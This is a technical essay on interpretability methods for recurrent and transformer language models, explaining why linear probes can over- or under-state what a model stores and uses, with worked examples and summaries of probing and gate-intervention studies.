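With good controls, the probe's score shows that the state carries the information, but not that the model uses it. The experimenter fitted the probe's weights to recover professions, whereas the model was trained to predict text, so the model may not compute what the probe computes. Even if a layer extracts the profession, later layers may ignore it, or other signals may outweigh it.

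### A number that the read-out skips

Take a Mamba channel whose state holds two numbers, (a, b), where b is 1 if John Doe is a baker and 0 if he isn't. Suppose the current token sets the read vector to C = (1, 0). The read-out is then

y = C · h = 1 × a + 0 × b = a.

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) returns b and identifies bakers without error. But C is (1, 0), so changing b to 1,000 would not change y. Each number in a Mamba state also decays separately, so b can't later affect the value of a. As long as C remains (1, 0), this channel outputs nothing about John Doe's profession.

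The read-out of a real head omits far more than one number. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from the phone-book tests, each head reads its state of 64 × 128 numbers with a single query and outputs 64 numbers. That leaves 64 × 127 = 8,128 independent ways to change the state without changing the read-out. A linear probe of the whole state can respond to all of them.

A trained model can answer correctly without an entire layer's state. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) describes a recurrent model with two blocks, each with a matrix state, that learned to return the value paired with a key. Setting the first block's state to zero just before the query cut accuracy to between 0.02 and 3.4 per cent in three training runs. Doing the same to the second block's state left accuracy above 99 per cent. The model didn't need the information in the second block's state at that point for these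 answers, even if a probe could decode it.

### Unread at one token, readable at the next

Mamba computes a new C for each token, so a layer that doesn't read b at one token may read it at a later one. Suppose a is 3, and b is 1 if John Doe is a baker and 0 if he isn't. When C is (1, 0), the read-out is 3 in both cases. If C is (0.6, 0.8) at a later token, and we ignore decay, the read-out is 2.6 if he is a baker and 1.8 if he isn't.

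*ReaDy* (Sun, Su et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. Read-outs from a fixed state determine the result of a new query only if the new query is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Otherwise, two states can give the same read-outs for every earlier query and different ones for the new query. If keys have 128 numbers, determining the whole state takes 128 linearly independent queries.

They also show that a later read-out equals a query to the earlier state plus the effect of the writes in between. In Mamba-2, decay only weakens that query. The delta rule can also change its direction, so information can move to a part of the state that the layer does read. Suppose a DeltaNet head holds (a, b) and writes the value v at full strength under the key (0.6, 0.8). The first number becomes

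0.64a − 0.48b + 0.6v.

The output of a head that always reads with (1, 0) now depends on b. Finding that a model doesn't use a token at one position therefore doesn't show that it never will. The test needs several continuations, including one in which the correct output depends on the token.

Sun and colleagues used unread information in the recurrent states of Qwen3.8-27B, a hybrid model whose weights they froze. They trained a small reader to pass this information to a drafter, the small model that proposes tokens in speculative decoding. For each proposed token, the reader applied its own query to the states of two layers and gave the drafter the result. With the reader, the system advanced by an average of 4.53 tokens per check, compared with 4.27 for a drafter that had further training but no access to the states.

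The states therefore seem to hold information about upcoming tokens that the drafter did not get from its usual inputs. Some of the gain could come from the reader's extra weights, which the comparison drafter lacked. The gain also does not show that Qwen itself gets this information from those states, since its attention layers could supply it from their cache instead.

### Properties that a task does not need

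Researchers questioned whether a network uses everything a probe can decode from it before Mamba existed. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied this by training networks on a task in which verb tense could not help. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an ordinary sample of equal size. Then they froze all the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in other sentences.

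The table shows the probes' accuracy for one network, a bidirectional LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense was only 63.8 per cent after ordinary training, and almost the same, 63.1 per cent, after training in which tense was constant.

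Their filter's tense labels agreed with an existing set for only 89 per cent of sentences, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. In half the strings, chosen at random, the experimenters inserted a c that did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the c with accuracy well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks.

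These experiments show that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require. They don't quite show that the network ignores the property, because a feature that doesn't help with the task can still affect the output. We should expect recurrent language models to store some unneeded information, since a layer writes each token into its state before it has processed the later text that determines which tokens are needed.

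### What a probe's weights do not locate

A probe can also succeed by removing noise that the model leaves in. Let the first number in a state be b + n and the second be n, where n comes from unrelated words. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts n and recovers b exactly. If the model reads the state with C = (1, 0), it gets b + n, and a large n can hide b. In a matrix state, n could be interference from other stored pairs.

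In this example, the probe gives the second number as much weight as the first, although the second number alone carries no information about b. Large weights in a probe therefore don't show where the model keeps or reads a token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a probe that tells true from false statements. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's activity into many separate features. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's answer in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times the rate for the features that lined up best with the probe's weights.

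The mismatch also makes some negative results hard to interpret. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six Pythia transformers at eight stages of training. From the earliest stage, probes could decode the variable of interest almost perfectly, but pushing the models' activity along the probe's weights had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Xun takes this as evidence that information becomes readable before it affects behaviour. But the models may have used the information through other directions, which the push would have missed.

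Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied small transformers on a task whose requirements were known, closing nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the nesting depth, but erasing the directions the probes found barely changed accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by about 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the decoded directions still help to compute where the attention goes.

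### A recurrent model that fails with half its memory decodable

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) reports a case much closer to the phone book. The models are mLSTMs, recurrent networks that add key-value pairs to a matrix much as Mamba-2 does. Each has a single block with four heads and about 78,000 parameters. The task is noisy associative recall. Key-value pairs appear in a text of 512 tokens, 80 per cent of which are noise, and at each query the model has to return the value paired with a given key.

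Accuracy on this task stays at about 3 per cent, which is chance, for hundreds or thousands of training steps. It then rises sharply to 90 per cent or more, unless the run ends first. With the standard settings, 3 of 16 runs solved the task within 2,000 steps. The study focused on a modified read-out that evens out the strengths of the different directions in the memory matrix before the query reads it. With this change, 9 of 16 runs succeeded.

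Aquino-Michaels then examined the memories of 32 trained models. For each query, he multiplied the memory by the key vector under which the layer had stored the right pair. He trained a linear probe to predict the value from the result and tested it on new texts. As a control, he repeated the procedure with the key of a different pair from the same text.

| Models | Model's own accuracy | Probe with right key | Probe with wrong key |
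|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 failed, standard read-out | 3–14% | 52.3% | 5.2% |
| 7 failed, modified read-out | about 3% | 52.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 solved, standard read-out | 93.3% | 88.4% | 5.0% |
| 9 solved, modified read-out | 97.1% | 98.3% | 5.0% |

He concludes that the failed models had stored about half of the pairs but had not learned to retrieve them. Other results in the study fit this account. Adding the delta rule kept the memory matrix much more varied, with an effective rank of 9.9 instead of 2.6, but only 2 of 16 runs solved the task. Letting the learning rate fall more slowly raised the number of successes from 3 to 11 with the same number of steps, so the standard model had enough capacity for the task.

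Even if the probe scores are taken at face value, the read-out doesn't explain the whole failure. A model that read its memory as well as the probe did would still get only about half the answers right. The solved models must therefore have improved their storage as well as their retrieval, as Aquino-Michaels acknowledges. The three solved models with the standard read-out also scored higher than their own probe (93.3 against 88.4 per cent), so a memory can hold more than the probe's score indicates.

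### What the stored key gives away

The experimenter gave the probe the stored key vector, which the model doesn't receive at a query. The model receives only the key token and has to compute a query vector that will retrieve the right value.

That vector may also have contained part of the answer. Decoding succeeded only with the key vector computed at the value's position. The short convolution mixes the value token there with the key token before it, so the key vector depends on the value. If the memory were the identity matrix for every text, it would hold nothing about any particular pair. Multiplying it by the key vector would still return the key vector unchanged, and a probe could learn to read the value from that.

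The wrong-key control can't detect this leak, because a wrong key would reveal the wrong pair's value and the probe would still score badly. A better control would keep the right key and replace the memory with one from a text that doesn't contain the pair. If the probe still scored about 52 per cent, the value would be coming from the key. The failed models probably store some pairs, since the layer adds to its memory as it processes the text, but 52.3 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how many.

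Aquino-Michaels also substituted the stored key for the query inside the full network. If the failed models had then answered correctly, this would have shown that their queries were at fault. But the substitution lowered the accuracy of models that had solved the task from 93–97 per cent to 19–40 per cent, so it can't show what is wrong with the failed models.

One reason the stored key can be a poor query is that it can overlap other keys. If John Doe's key is (1, 0) and another person's is (0.8, 0.6), the query (1, −4/3) overlaps his key by 1 and the other key by 0, so it returns only his value. His own key would also return part of the other person's value. Training can produce queries like this, and the rest of the network then adapts to what they return. The failed models may have had poor queries, later steps that could not turn a read-out into the right token, or both. Adding the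 modified read-out at test time left all 12 of the failed models that were at chance still at chance.

This single-author preprint studies one artificial task, using models about 100,000 times smaller than the Mamba-2 model in the phone-book tests. Yarden and colleagues attribute that model's failures in those tests to poor storage rather than poor read-out. The preprint makes it plausible that a recurrent memory can fail at read-out, but it doesn't establish how common such failures are.

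### Transformers that get it wrong while a probe gets it right

In a transformer, the cache still has an entry for every earlier token, so a wrong answer can't be due to forgetting. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) uses this fact to study errors on the N-back task, a memory test from psychology. The model reads a series of letters and decides for each whether it matches the letter N places earlier. In a 2-back test with the letters "r t k r", the last "r" is a lure because it matches the letter three places back, not two.

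Gong tested 15 pretrained transformers with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, they wrongly accepted a median of 79 per cent of lures one place off, but only 4 per cent of other non-matches. He then trained linear probes on the residual stream to tell true matches from lures. To compare the probes with the models' own answers, he calculated how often a random match scored higher than a random lure, which would be 50 per cent by chance.

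| Median over 15 models | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model's own preference | 63% | 58% |
| Probe at the best depth | 100% | 98% |
| Wrongly accepted lures that the probe labelled correctly | 95% | 86% |

This is better evidence that information goes unused than a high probe score alone, because the models' outputs barely distinguished the two cases. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from many labelled examples, whereas the models had only an instruction and three worked sequences. But misunderstanding the task is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because in 76 of 90 combinations of model and N, the answers fitted the intended value of N better than any other.

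Gong also examined true matches that the models had rejected. In most of these cases, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had found the right letter. In 27 to 43 per cent, depending on N, their outputs also pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it. These are failures at the last of the four steps, because the model extracted the information but the information didn't determine the output.

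Interference from other letters explains some of the models' errors. When Gong halved the information about letter identity in every earlier item except the target, the models became better at telling matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 tests. Removing random directions had no such effect. Because the intervention changed the competing letters rather than the information the probe had decoded, it is clearer evidence of why the models erred than of what they did with that information.

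Changing the wording of a text can also make a model answer less accurately even when a probe still recovers the correct answer. In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) gave transformers two items with opposite states, such as online and offline, and then a statement, worded in sixteen ways, that linked another item to one of the two. Probes on the cache entries for that statement recovered the linked state with 99 to 100 per cent accuracy under every wording, while the models' answers were between 39 and 98 per cent correct. KDA, a recurrent model, showed a similar gap between prompts in Lindqvist and Orvieto's tests.

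These results suggest that a probe of a recurrent model could succeed on the same texts where the model fails. They can't show how many recurrent failures are of this kind, because a recurrent state can also lose the token. Interference also works differently in recurrent models. Gong could weaken each competing letter in its own position and leave the target alone, but a matrix state combines the competing values and the target in one sum, which makes it harder to tell poor storage from poor read-out.

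Gong also trained small recurrent networks on the task. A selective state-space model with a state of 512 numbers got much worse as N grew, while an LSTM with the same state size solved the task at every N. The state-space model's errors resemble those of the transformers, but without a probe of its state, they could equally come from letters it had stored badly or lost.

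## Why a failed probe does not show that the token is gone

A linear probe can lose track of a token that the state still holds exactly. Take a binary version of the earlier one-number state that stored a text in its digits. It halves at each step and then adds a random bit b_t, either 0 or 1:

h_t = h_(t−1) / 2 + b_t.

After the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state is 1.625, which is 1.101 in binary. Its digits are the four bits in reverse order. Multiplying the state by 2^k and dropping the fraction gives an integer that is odd if the bit from k steps back was 1 and even if it was 0. For two steps back, 4 × 1.625 is 6.5, and 6 is even, so the bit was 0.

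A linear probe of a single number can only compare it with a threshold. This works for the latest bit, because the state is at least 1 exactly when that bit is 1. For the bit before it, the state's range from 0 to 2 splits into four equal intervals, where the bit is 0, 1, 0 and 1. The best threshold gets three of the four right. For k steps back there are 2^(k+1) alternating intervals. A threshold at the end of the first interval gets that one right, along with the 2^k intervals where the bit is 1, so

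accuracy = (2^k + 1) / 2^(k+1) = 1/2 + 1/2^(k+1).

| Steps back | Weight of the bit in the state | Best single threshold | Exact decoder |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 56.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 50.05% | 100% |

The state has lost nothing, although the third column looks like a forgetting curve. The decay weights seem to confirm forgetting because the probe's lead over chance is always half the weight, but only rounding destroys information here. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so rounding removes or garbles bits from more than about 23 steps back.

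A somewhat larger probe doesn't help much. For a token k steps back, a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs) needs at least 2^(k+1) − 2 units to separate the intervals, or 2,046 for ten steps back. A decoder that works one digit at a time needs only a single threshold. It reads the leading digit, subtracts it, doubles the remainder and repeats.

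### Tokens stored at different scales

Networks can learn a similar code through training. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs, an older type of gated recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them. Each symbol the network produced became its next input. Networks with states of 48 and 64 numbers repeated 95 and 97 per cent of sequences correctly, and larger ones repeated practically all of them.

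The researchers first looked for linear storage. They trained a rotation of the state that gave each position in the sequence its own set of directions, then copied the contents of some sets from one sequence's state into another's. If the third symbol has its own directions, copying their contents should make the network repeat the sequence with only that symbol changed. This worked every time when the state held 1,024 numbers and 91 per cent of the time when it held 512, but never when it held 48 or 64. Assigning directions to pairs of neighbouring symbols explained most of the behaviour at 256 numbers and about half at 128, but only 1 per cent in the two smallest networks.

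In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually together, which suggested that each symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. In the large networks, the gates of individual channels closed sharply at different positions, so each channel preserved what it held at that moment.

Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation and illustrate it with a toy model in which each symbol has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Let a be (1, 0) and b be (0, 1). The sequence "b a b" then gives

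(0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.4, 1.16).

The second number is larger, so the first symbol was b. Subtracting it leaves (0.4, 0.16), so the second symbol was a. Subtracting that leaves (0, 0.16), so the third was b. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later symbols together can't outweigh the current one. No linear subspace isolates the third symbol, because the first b lies in the same direction.

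To test this account, the researchers edited the trained networks' states. They subtracted a learned vector for the symbol at one position and added the vector for another symbol, both at the scale of that position. The two smallest networks then produced the edited sequence in 83 and 87 per cent of cases. The same edit worked in 94 to 95 per cent of cases in the two largest networks, which do have linear storage. Its success alone therefore doesn't show that a network stores symbols by scale, and the evidence that the small networks do so also depends on the failure of the linear edits.

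The same study compared probes of the final state. The table shows their accuracy for networks with a 64-number state, trained with or without their own output as input during repetition.

| Probe | Network with feedback | Network without feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Small neural network | 4% | 95% |
| Removes one symbol at a time | 97% | 96% |

Both networks had learned the task, getting 97 and 100 per cent of sequences correct. Someone using only the linear probe would conclude that one network had forgotten nearly everything and the other almost nothing.

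These scores probably count whole sequences, because guessing a single symbol out of 30 would succeed 3.3 per cent of the time. The linear probe may therefore have recovered some symbols, most likely the first ones, and still scored 1 per cent. Csordás and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that decoding an onion representation without feedback is impossible. Their successful probe receives only the state, and a deep enough feed-forward network could do the same subtractions in successive layers.

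A probe designed for one nonlinear code can miss another. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) found the same shrinking scale in a recurrent network trained to repeat words, but the direction encoding each speech sound also rotated with the sound's position.

Nobody has yet shown that Mamba relies on such a code, though its update rule makes one possible. If we ignore the short convolution, a given word always adds the same values to the first layer's state. Early and late occurrences of the word then differ only in how much those values have decayed.

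### A working memory that linear probes miss

Csordás and colleagues eventually found a probe that worked. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Samuel Larson describes a memory that linear probes failed to read, although the model used it almost perfectly. He trained a small DeltaNet variant with two blocks, each of which has a state of 64 × 64 numbers. Each key includes a fixed random vector for its token. Each text links 32 tokens in a random cycle, so that each token is the key for the next, and the model then has to predict which token follows a given one.

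The model answered 99.95 per cent of queries correctly, averaged over three training runs. Chance was 3.1 per cent, since the model chose among the 32 tokens. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or more when Larson added filler to extend the text before the query from 224 to 1,798 tokens.

This is the model that failed once Larson set its first block's state to zero, with 3.4 per cent or less correct, but hardly needed the second block's state. It answered from its saved states without rereading the pairs, so the first block's state alone must have held nearly all of them. (In two runs the score without that state was close to zero, far below chance, perhaps because the queried token is among the 32 candidates. A model with an empty memory that simply repeats it is always wrong.)

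Larson next trained ridge probes on 24,576 examples to predict the vector of the correct answer. Ridge probes are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. A cosine of 1 between the predicted and correct vectors would mean that the direction was exactly right. As a control, he fitted the same probes to shuffled data.

| What the probe received | Cosine | Shuffled control |
|---|---:|---:|
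| First state, read with the first block's query | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Second state, read with a query computed from the token embeddings | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| Second state, read with the query from a full run | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| Last hidden vector before the output | 0.894 | 0.094 |

Going by the probes, the first state holds almost nothing about the answer and the second holds a little. Zeroing the states gave the opposite result.

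The probe results come from a single, separately trained copy of the model. Larson also chose the penalty strength on the same data he used for scoring, but this could only have raised the probes' scores, so it doesn't explain their failure. The study also can't show where the memory's limit lies, because the model that scored at chance with 48 pairs had only a quarter of the training.

Several read-outs remain untested. Larson used the query from a full run only on the second state. He didn't read the first state with the key vectors under which the model had stored the pairs, although in Aquino-Michaels's mLSTM study the choice of key vector determined whether a probe succeeded. He also didn't fix one key and probe all 4,096 numbers of the first state, or train a nonlinear decoder. Picking the right token out of 32 would also have been easier for a probe than reconstructing the token's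 vector. Larson rightly concludes that the failures don't show that every linear read-out would fail, or that the storage is nonlinear.

### Other ways to miss a stored token

*Too few examples.* The profession probe of Yarden and colleagues had about a million inputs per layer but only 12,000 training prompts. To see what this ratio can do, suppose that two professions shift the state by m standard deviations in opposite directions, and that the rest of the state is independent noise. The best possible linear probe scores Φ(m), where Φ is again the normal probability. A simple probe that learns the direction by averaging n examples in D dimensions scores about

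Φ(m² / √(m² + D/n)).

For m = 2, the best probe scores 98 per cent and the trained probe scores 66, though with a million prompts the trained probe would have scored 96. If the trace fades to half its strength, the best probe still scores 84 per cent, but the trained probe drops to 54, close to chance. The problem is probably less severe with real states, because their numbers are correlated and each training prompt supplied several of them. Even so, a probe trained on too little data can make a fading token look as if it has disappeared.

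A linear probe can fail on a token that is still in the state because it lacks the key the token was stored with. Suppose a head stores 1 for a baker and −1 for anyone else, multiplied by a key that is 1 in half the prompts and −1 in the other half. The stored number is 1 for a baker with key 1 and also for a non-baker with key −1. A linear probe of that number scores 50 per cent, but multiplying the number by the key recovers the profession every time. In the phone books, the target's name differs from prompt to prompt, so its key probably does too. A linear probe of the whole state can find the profession only if the keys of the target entries have something in common.

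A probe can miss a retained token because it reads the wrong layer or tensor. In the word-list tests of *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, the lens missed most of the recoverable words when it was applied to only a few layers. An apparent trend across Mamba generations disappeared once the lens was applied to the same share of layers in each. In the Seattle example, the city dropped out of the top hundred words at every layer of Mamba-2's residual stream at the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end of the prompt. A probe of the residual stream at "its northern border" could have suggested that the model had lost the city, although it was still readable in the state.

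A probe can fail because all states share a large component. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the final state of Mamba-130M over its 16 numbers per channel and trained a small network on the result to judge whether sentences were grammatical. In all three runs, the probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences, although 322 belonged to the other class. Wagh and Singh attribute this to the states pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.9999, so the probe's input hardly varies.

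States with a high cosine similarity can still be distinguishable. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. Subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The same averaged state also gave 79.0 per cent accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews, so it must vary in at least one useful way. Subtracting each number's average across sentences and keeping the 16 numbers separate would have been a fairer test.

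Measured memory can fall below the value that a theorem correctly predicts. The memory capacity of a recurrent network is the sum, over all delays, of the share of variance in the input at each delay that a linear read-out can explain. For the halving state, the total is exactly 1, with 0.75 for the latest bit and a quarter as much for each bit further back. Published measurements of the capacity of linear echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are fixed rather than trained, often contradicted the proven value. In *Memory of recurrent networks*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023) traced the discrepancies entirely to numerical problems in the calculations. With more robust methods, the measured memory curves agreed with the theory.

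### What a low score measures

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of decoders that an observer can use:

usable information = H_V(token) − H_V(token | state).

The first term is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve without the state, and the second is the lowest it can achieve with the state. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference is the ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which fully determines its plaintext but is useless to a reader who can't break the code.

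The halving state contains one full bit of information about the input from one step back. A decoder with a single threshold, free to assign any probability to each side, can recover at most 0.31 bits of it. For the input two steps back, the same decoder can recover at most 0.14 bits.

Computation can increase usable information but not mutual information. Larson's model computed its last hidden vector from its states and the query, so that vector can't contain more information about the pairs than the states and the query did. Yet the linear probe's cosine rose from 0.12 at the first state to 0.89 at the hidden vector, because the later steps had put the answer into a form that a linear probe could read.

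A low score is therefore compatible with a large amount of stored information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues make this precise in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. A probe's expected loss is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state, plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The penalty is never negative, so

information in the state ≥ initial uncertainty − probe's loss.

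The retention curve described earlier relies on this bound. It uses 1,024 equally likely words, so identifying one takes 10 bits. If the probe's loss on new texts is 9.8 bits, the state contains at least 0.2 bits about the word, but it could contain all 10. If the loss is 10.3 bits, the lower bound is −0.3, which is no constraint because information can't be negative.

The model's own answers also give a lower bound on the information in its states. Larson's model almost always picked the right one of 31 possible successors, so its states must have held about 4.9 bits about each answer, however badly the probes did.

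Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, even if it is complex, because it gives the tightest bound. This is good advice for finding out whether a token is present, but it doesn't help measure how easily a later layer could read the token, because that depends on which decoders one allows. Larger probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that the possible error in an estimate of usable information shrinks with the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V.

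Pimentel and colleagues also assume that every context produces a different vector, and they ignore the limits of numerical precision. If the same were assumed of a recurrent state, the state would determine all the text before it, and no token could be missing. A test of whether a token is gone therefore has to compare the rounded numbers that the model stores.

### How to show that a token is gone

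One test for whether the token is gone needs no probe or training data. It runs the model on two prompts that are identical except that John Doe is a baker in one and a lawyer in the other, then compares everything the model carries forward at some later token: the recurrent states of all layers, the convolution buffers and, in a hybrid, the KV cache. If every number is the same, no decoder can tell the two prompts apart, and the model will continue both in the same way.

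If two professions lead to the same state, the model can no longer distinguish those two, but it may still distinguish others. The experimenter can conclude that nothing about the profession remains only if all 20 versions of the prompt lead to the same state, and that conclusion holds only for the surrounding text tested. The experimenter should also run one prompt twice to check for tiny differences caused by parallel hardware, which can add numbers in a different order each time.

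*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) makes a similar comparison in transformers. It counts two prompts as colliding if their vectors at the last token are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. This tolerance would be too loose to prove that a bit is gone from the halving state, because only exact equality rules out every decoder. Changing the bit from 20 steps back moves that state by 2⁻²⁰, which is slightly less than 10⁻⁶, but a 32-bit number near 1 can represent changes as small as 2⁻²³.

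If the states differ, the token has left some trace, but a decoder without access to the rest of the text may still be unable to use it. Suppose the state is b + n, where b is a random bit and n is a whole number from 0 to 999 that depends on the other words. With the other words fixed, changing b always changes the state. But across texts, a state of 501 could be 1 + 500 or 0 + 501. Only the states 0 and 1000 determine b, so on average the state contains 0.001 bits of information about it.

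Exact matches are probably rare in large models. In the three heads of Mamba-2 where Chen and colleagues found almost no decay, a token's trace would survive far longer than 8,000 tokens. If even one such head writes the profession, the model's full states will differ. The test is more likely to find a match within a single head that decays quickly, or after a delta-rule write that fully replaces the old value. If a text exceeds the counting bound, some information must be missing even without a test to show it, but the bound doesn't identify the token.

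When the states don't match exactly, an experimenter can still measure how faint a trace the probe would detect. Csordás and colleagues did a basic check of this kind by training a fresh copy of the GRU's own decoder on the final states. It recovered 98 per cent of the sequences from the 64-number network, so missing information couldn't explain the linear probe's failure.

When a model's decoder is unknown, the experimenter can take the difference between the baker and lawyer states just after the model reads the profession, scale it down and add it to states from other texts. If the probe detects this added trace at 5 per cent of its original strength but not at 2 per cent, a failure on the real states suggests that any trace in the same form has fallen below about 5 per cent. A trace that later layers or updates have changed into another form could still be much stronger.

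## What interventions on states and gates add

Only an intervention can show that a model uses what a probe decodes from its state. Yarden and colleagues combined probing and intervention on their phone-book prompts, which name the person in advance, so the model needs to store very little.

### One extra word in the phone book

Yarden and colleagues made a second version of each prompt by adding the word "target" before the requested entry, as in "target John Doe: 3948874628". The word adds at most two tokens. They ran 500 prompts at each length, with up to 200 entries per prompt for the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model and up to 500 for Codestral-Mamba, the more accurate of the two.

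Accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew without the mark, but fell much less with it. The mark more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. It gives the model no new information, since the name already identifies the entry, but the model reads the mark just before the digits, whereas the request may be hundreds of tokens back.

Likewise, the profession probe recovered the target's profession more accurately, and from earlier layers, when the entry had the mark. With the mark, the gap between the average selection gate for the target's digits and the average for other people's digits was also larger and appeared in earlier layers.

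### Swapping the gates of ten tokens

To test whether the gates cause the difference in accuracy, Yarden and colleagues recorded the gates at the target's ten digit tokens in both versions of a prompt. When they ran the unmarked version with the gates from the marked one, accuracy rose almost to the marked level. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on marked prompts to the unmarked level. Although the swap involved only ten tokens, it covered every head in every layer, so it replaced 10 × 56 × 128 = 71,680 gate values in the 8-billion-parameter model.

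Another experiment multiplied the gates of the ten digits by a constant. Large enough factors brought accuracy close to perfect, and factors below 1 could bring it close to zero. This shows that the model can store and return a number it would otherwise get wrong. It is not a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know in advance which entry matters.

Stronger writing may not be the only reason it works, because a larger gate also erases more of the old state. Suppose all ten digits have a gate of 0.1 and the experimenter raises it to 0.5. The effect depends on the head's decay constant A:

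| After the tenth digit | Gate 0.1 | Gate 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A = −0.01: trace of the first digit | 0.099 | 0.478 |
| A = −0.01: share of the older state left | 99% | 95% |
| A = −1: trace of the first digit | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| A = −1: share of the older state left | 37% | 0.7% |

In the slow head, the larger gates strengthen the number's trace and leave the older entries almost intact. In the fast head, they erase nearly all the older entries, and the later digits erase most of the first digit. The gain in accuracy could therefore come from a stronger trace, weaker older entries, or both in different heads. Scaling the write vector B_t instead of the gate would separate the two effects, because it would strengthen the write without changing the decay.

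### Was the number badly stored or badly read?

The profession probe can't support Yarden and colleagues' conclusion that the model fails because it stores the target badly, rather than because it can't extract it at the end. A linear probe of the whole state works only if the target entries have something in common across prompts, and the word "target" may give them that common feature. The probe's score could then rise even if the model stored the profession no more strongly than before. The comparison also uses two different tasks, since the probe predicted professions while the accuracy figures are for phone numbers.

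After the target entry, the marked and unmarked prompts are identical, and a purely recurrent model carries nothing past that entry except its states and convolution buffers. Any later difference in its answers must come from those states and buffers, so the mark must have improved what the model stored. The gate swaps are needed only to show that most of this improvement comes from the gates.

The second half, that the read-out is not at fault, has no such support. All the swaps were at the digit tokens, not at the end of the prompt, where the model retrieves the number. A stronger write can also compensate for a poor query. Suppose the query overlaps John Doe's key by only 0.5, so his value comes back at half strength, while a competing value comes back at 0.7 and the model answers wrongly. If the layer writes his value twice as strongly, it comes back at 1 and the model answers correctly.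 But a query that matched his key would also have returned it at 1, with no change to the write.

Weak writing thus contributes to the failures on unmarked prompts, but a better read-out might recover some of the missed numbers from the same states. Changing the queries at the end of an unmarked prompt, without changing the states, would show how many can be recovered this way.

### Relevance that arrives too late

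A model can write the one number it needs weakly because each layer computes its gate from the current token's representation in that layer. In the first layer, that representation encodes only a digit, so a 3 in John Doe's number gets the same gate as any other 3. A later layer can treat them differently only if earlier layers have read the requested name from their states and added to the representation that this entry matches it.

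Yarden and colleagues measured how many layers this takes by training linear probes on the last digit of each entry to tell the target from the others. The probes succeeded after one or two layers with the mark, but reached their full accuracy only after nearly ten without it. Probes given only a layer's gates, one per head, lagged further behind. Their scores began to rise at about the layer where relevance first appeared in the representation and kept rising over roughly ten layers.

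They then repeated the gate swap on a growing number of layers, starting with layer 1 alone, then layers 1 and 2, and so on. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. In some of these, a probe could already read relevance perfectly from the representation, but the gates did not yet reflect it well. Swapping the layers' whole inputs at the ten digits gave a similar curve, although this also changes B_t and C_t. The gates therefore seem to matter most in these layers. This would mean that the layers that need to store the number process it before their gates reflect its relevance.

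The evidence fits this account, but the timing is less certain than it appears from the curves. Swapping the gates in an early layer changes the inputs and gates of every later layer, so the curve doesn't isolate each layer's own contribution. A probe of the gates shows only that some weighted sum of them separates the target from other entries, which could be true even if all the gates were too small.

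It is also unclear whether the architecture or the training causes the failure. Yarden and colleagues leave both possibilities open in their conclusions, but in their limitations section they call the failure a fundamental architectural bottleneck. Jelassi and colleagues' small Mamba models are evidence against an architectural bottleneck, because they retrieved perfectly after training with the request placed first. However, the strings in that study were far shorter than a phone book.

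### Moving a state from one prompt to another

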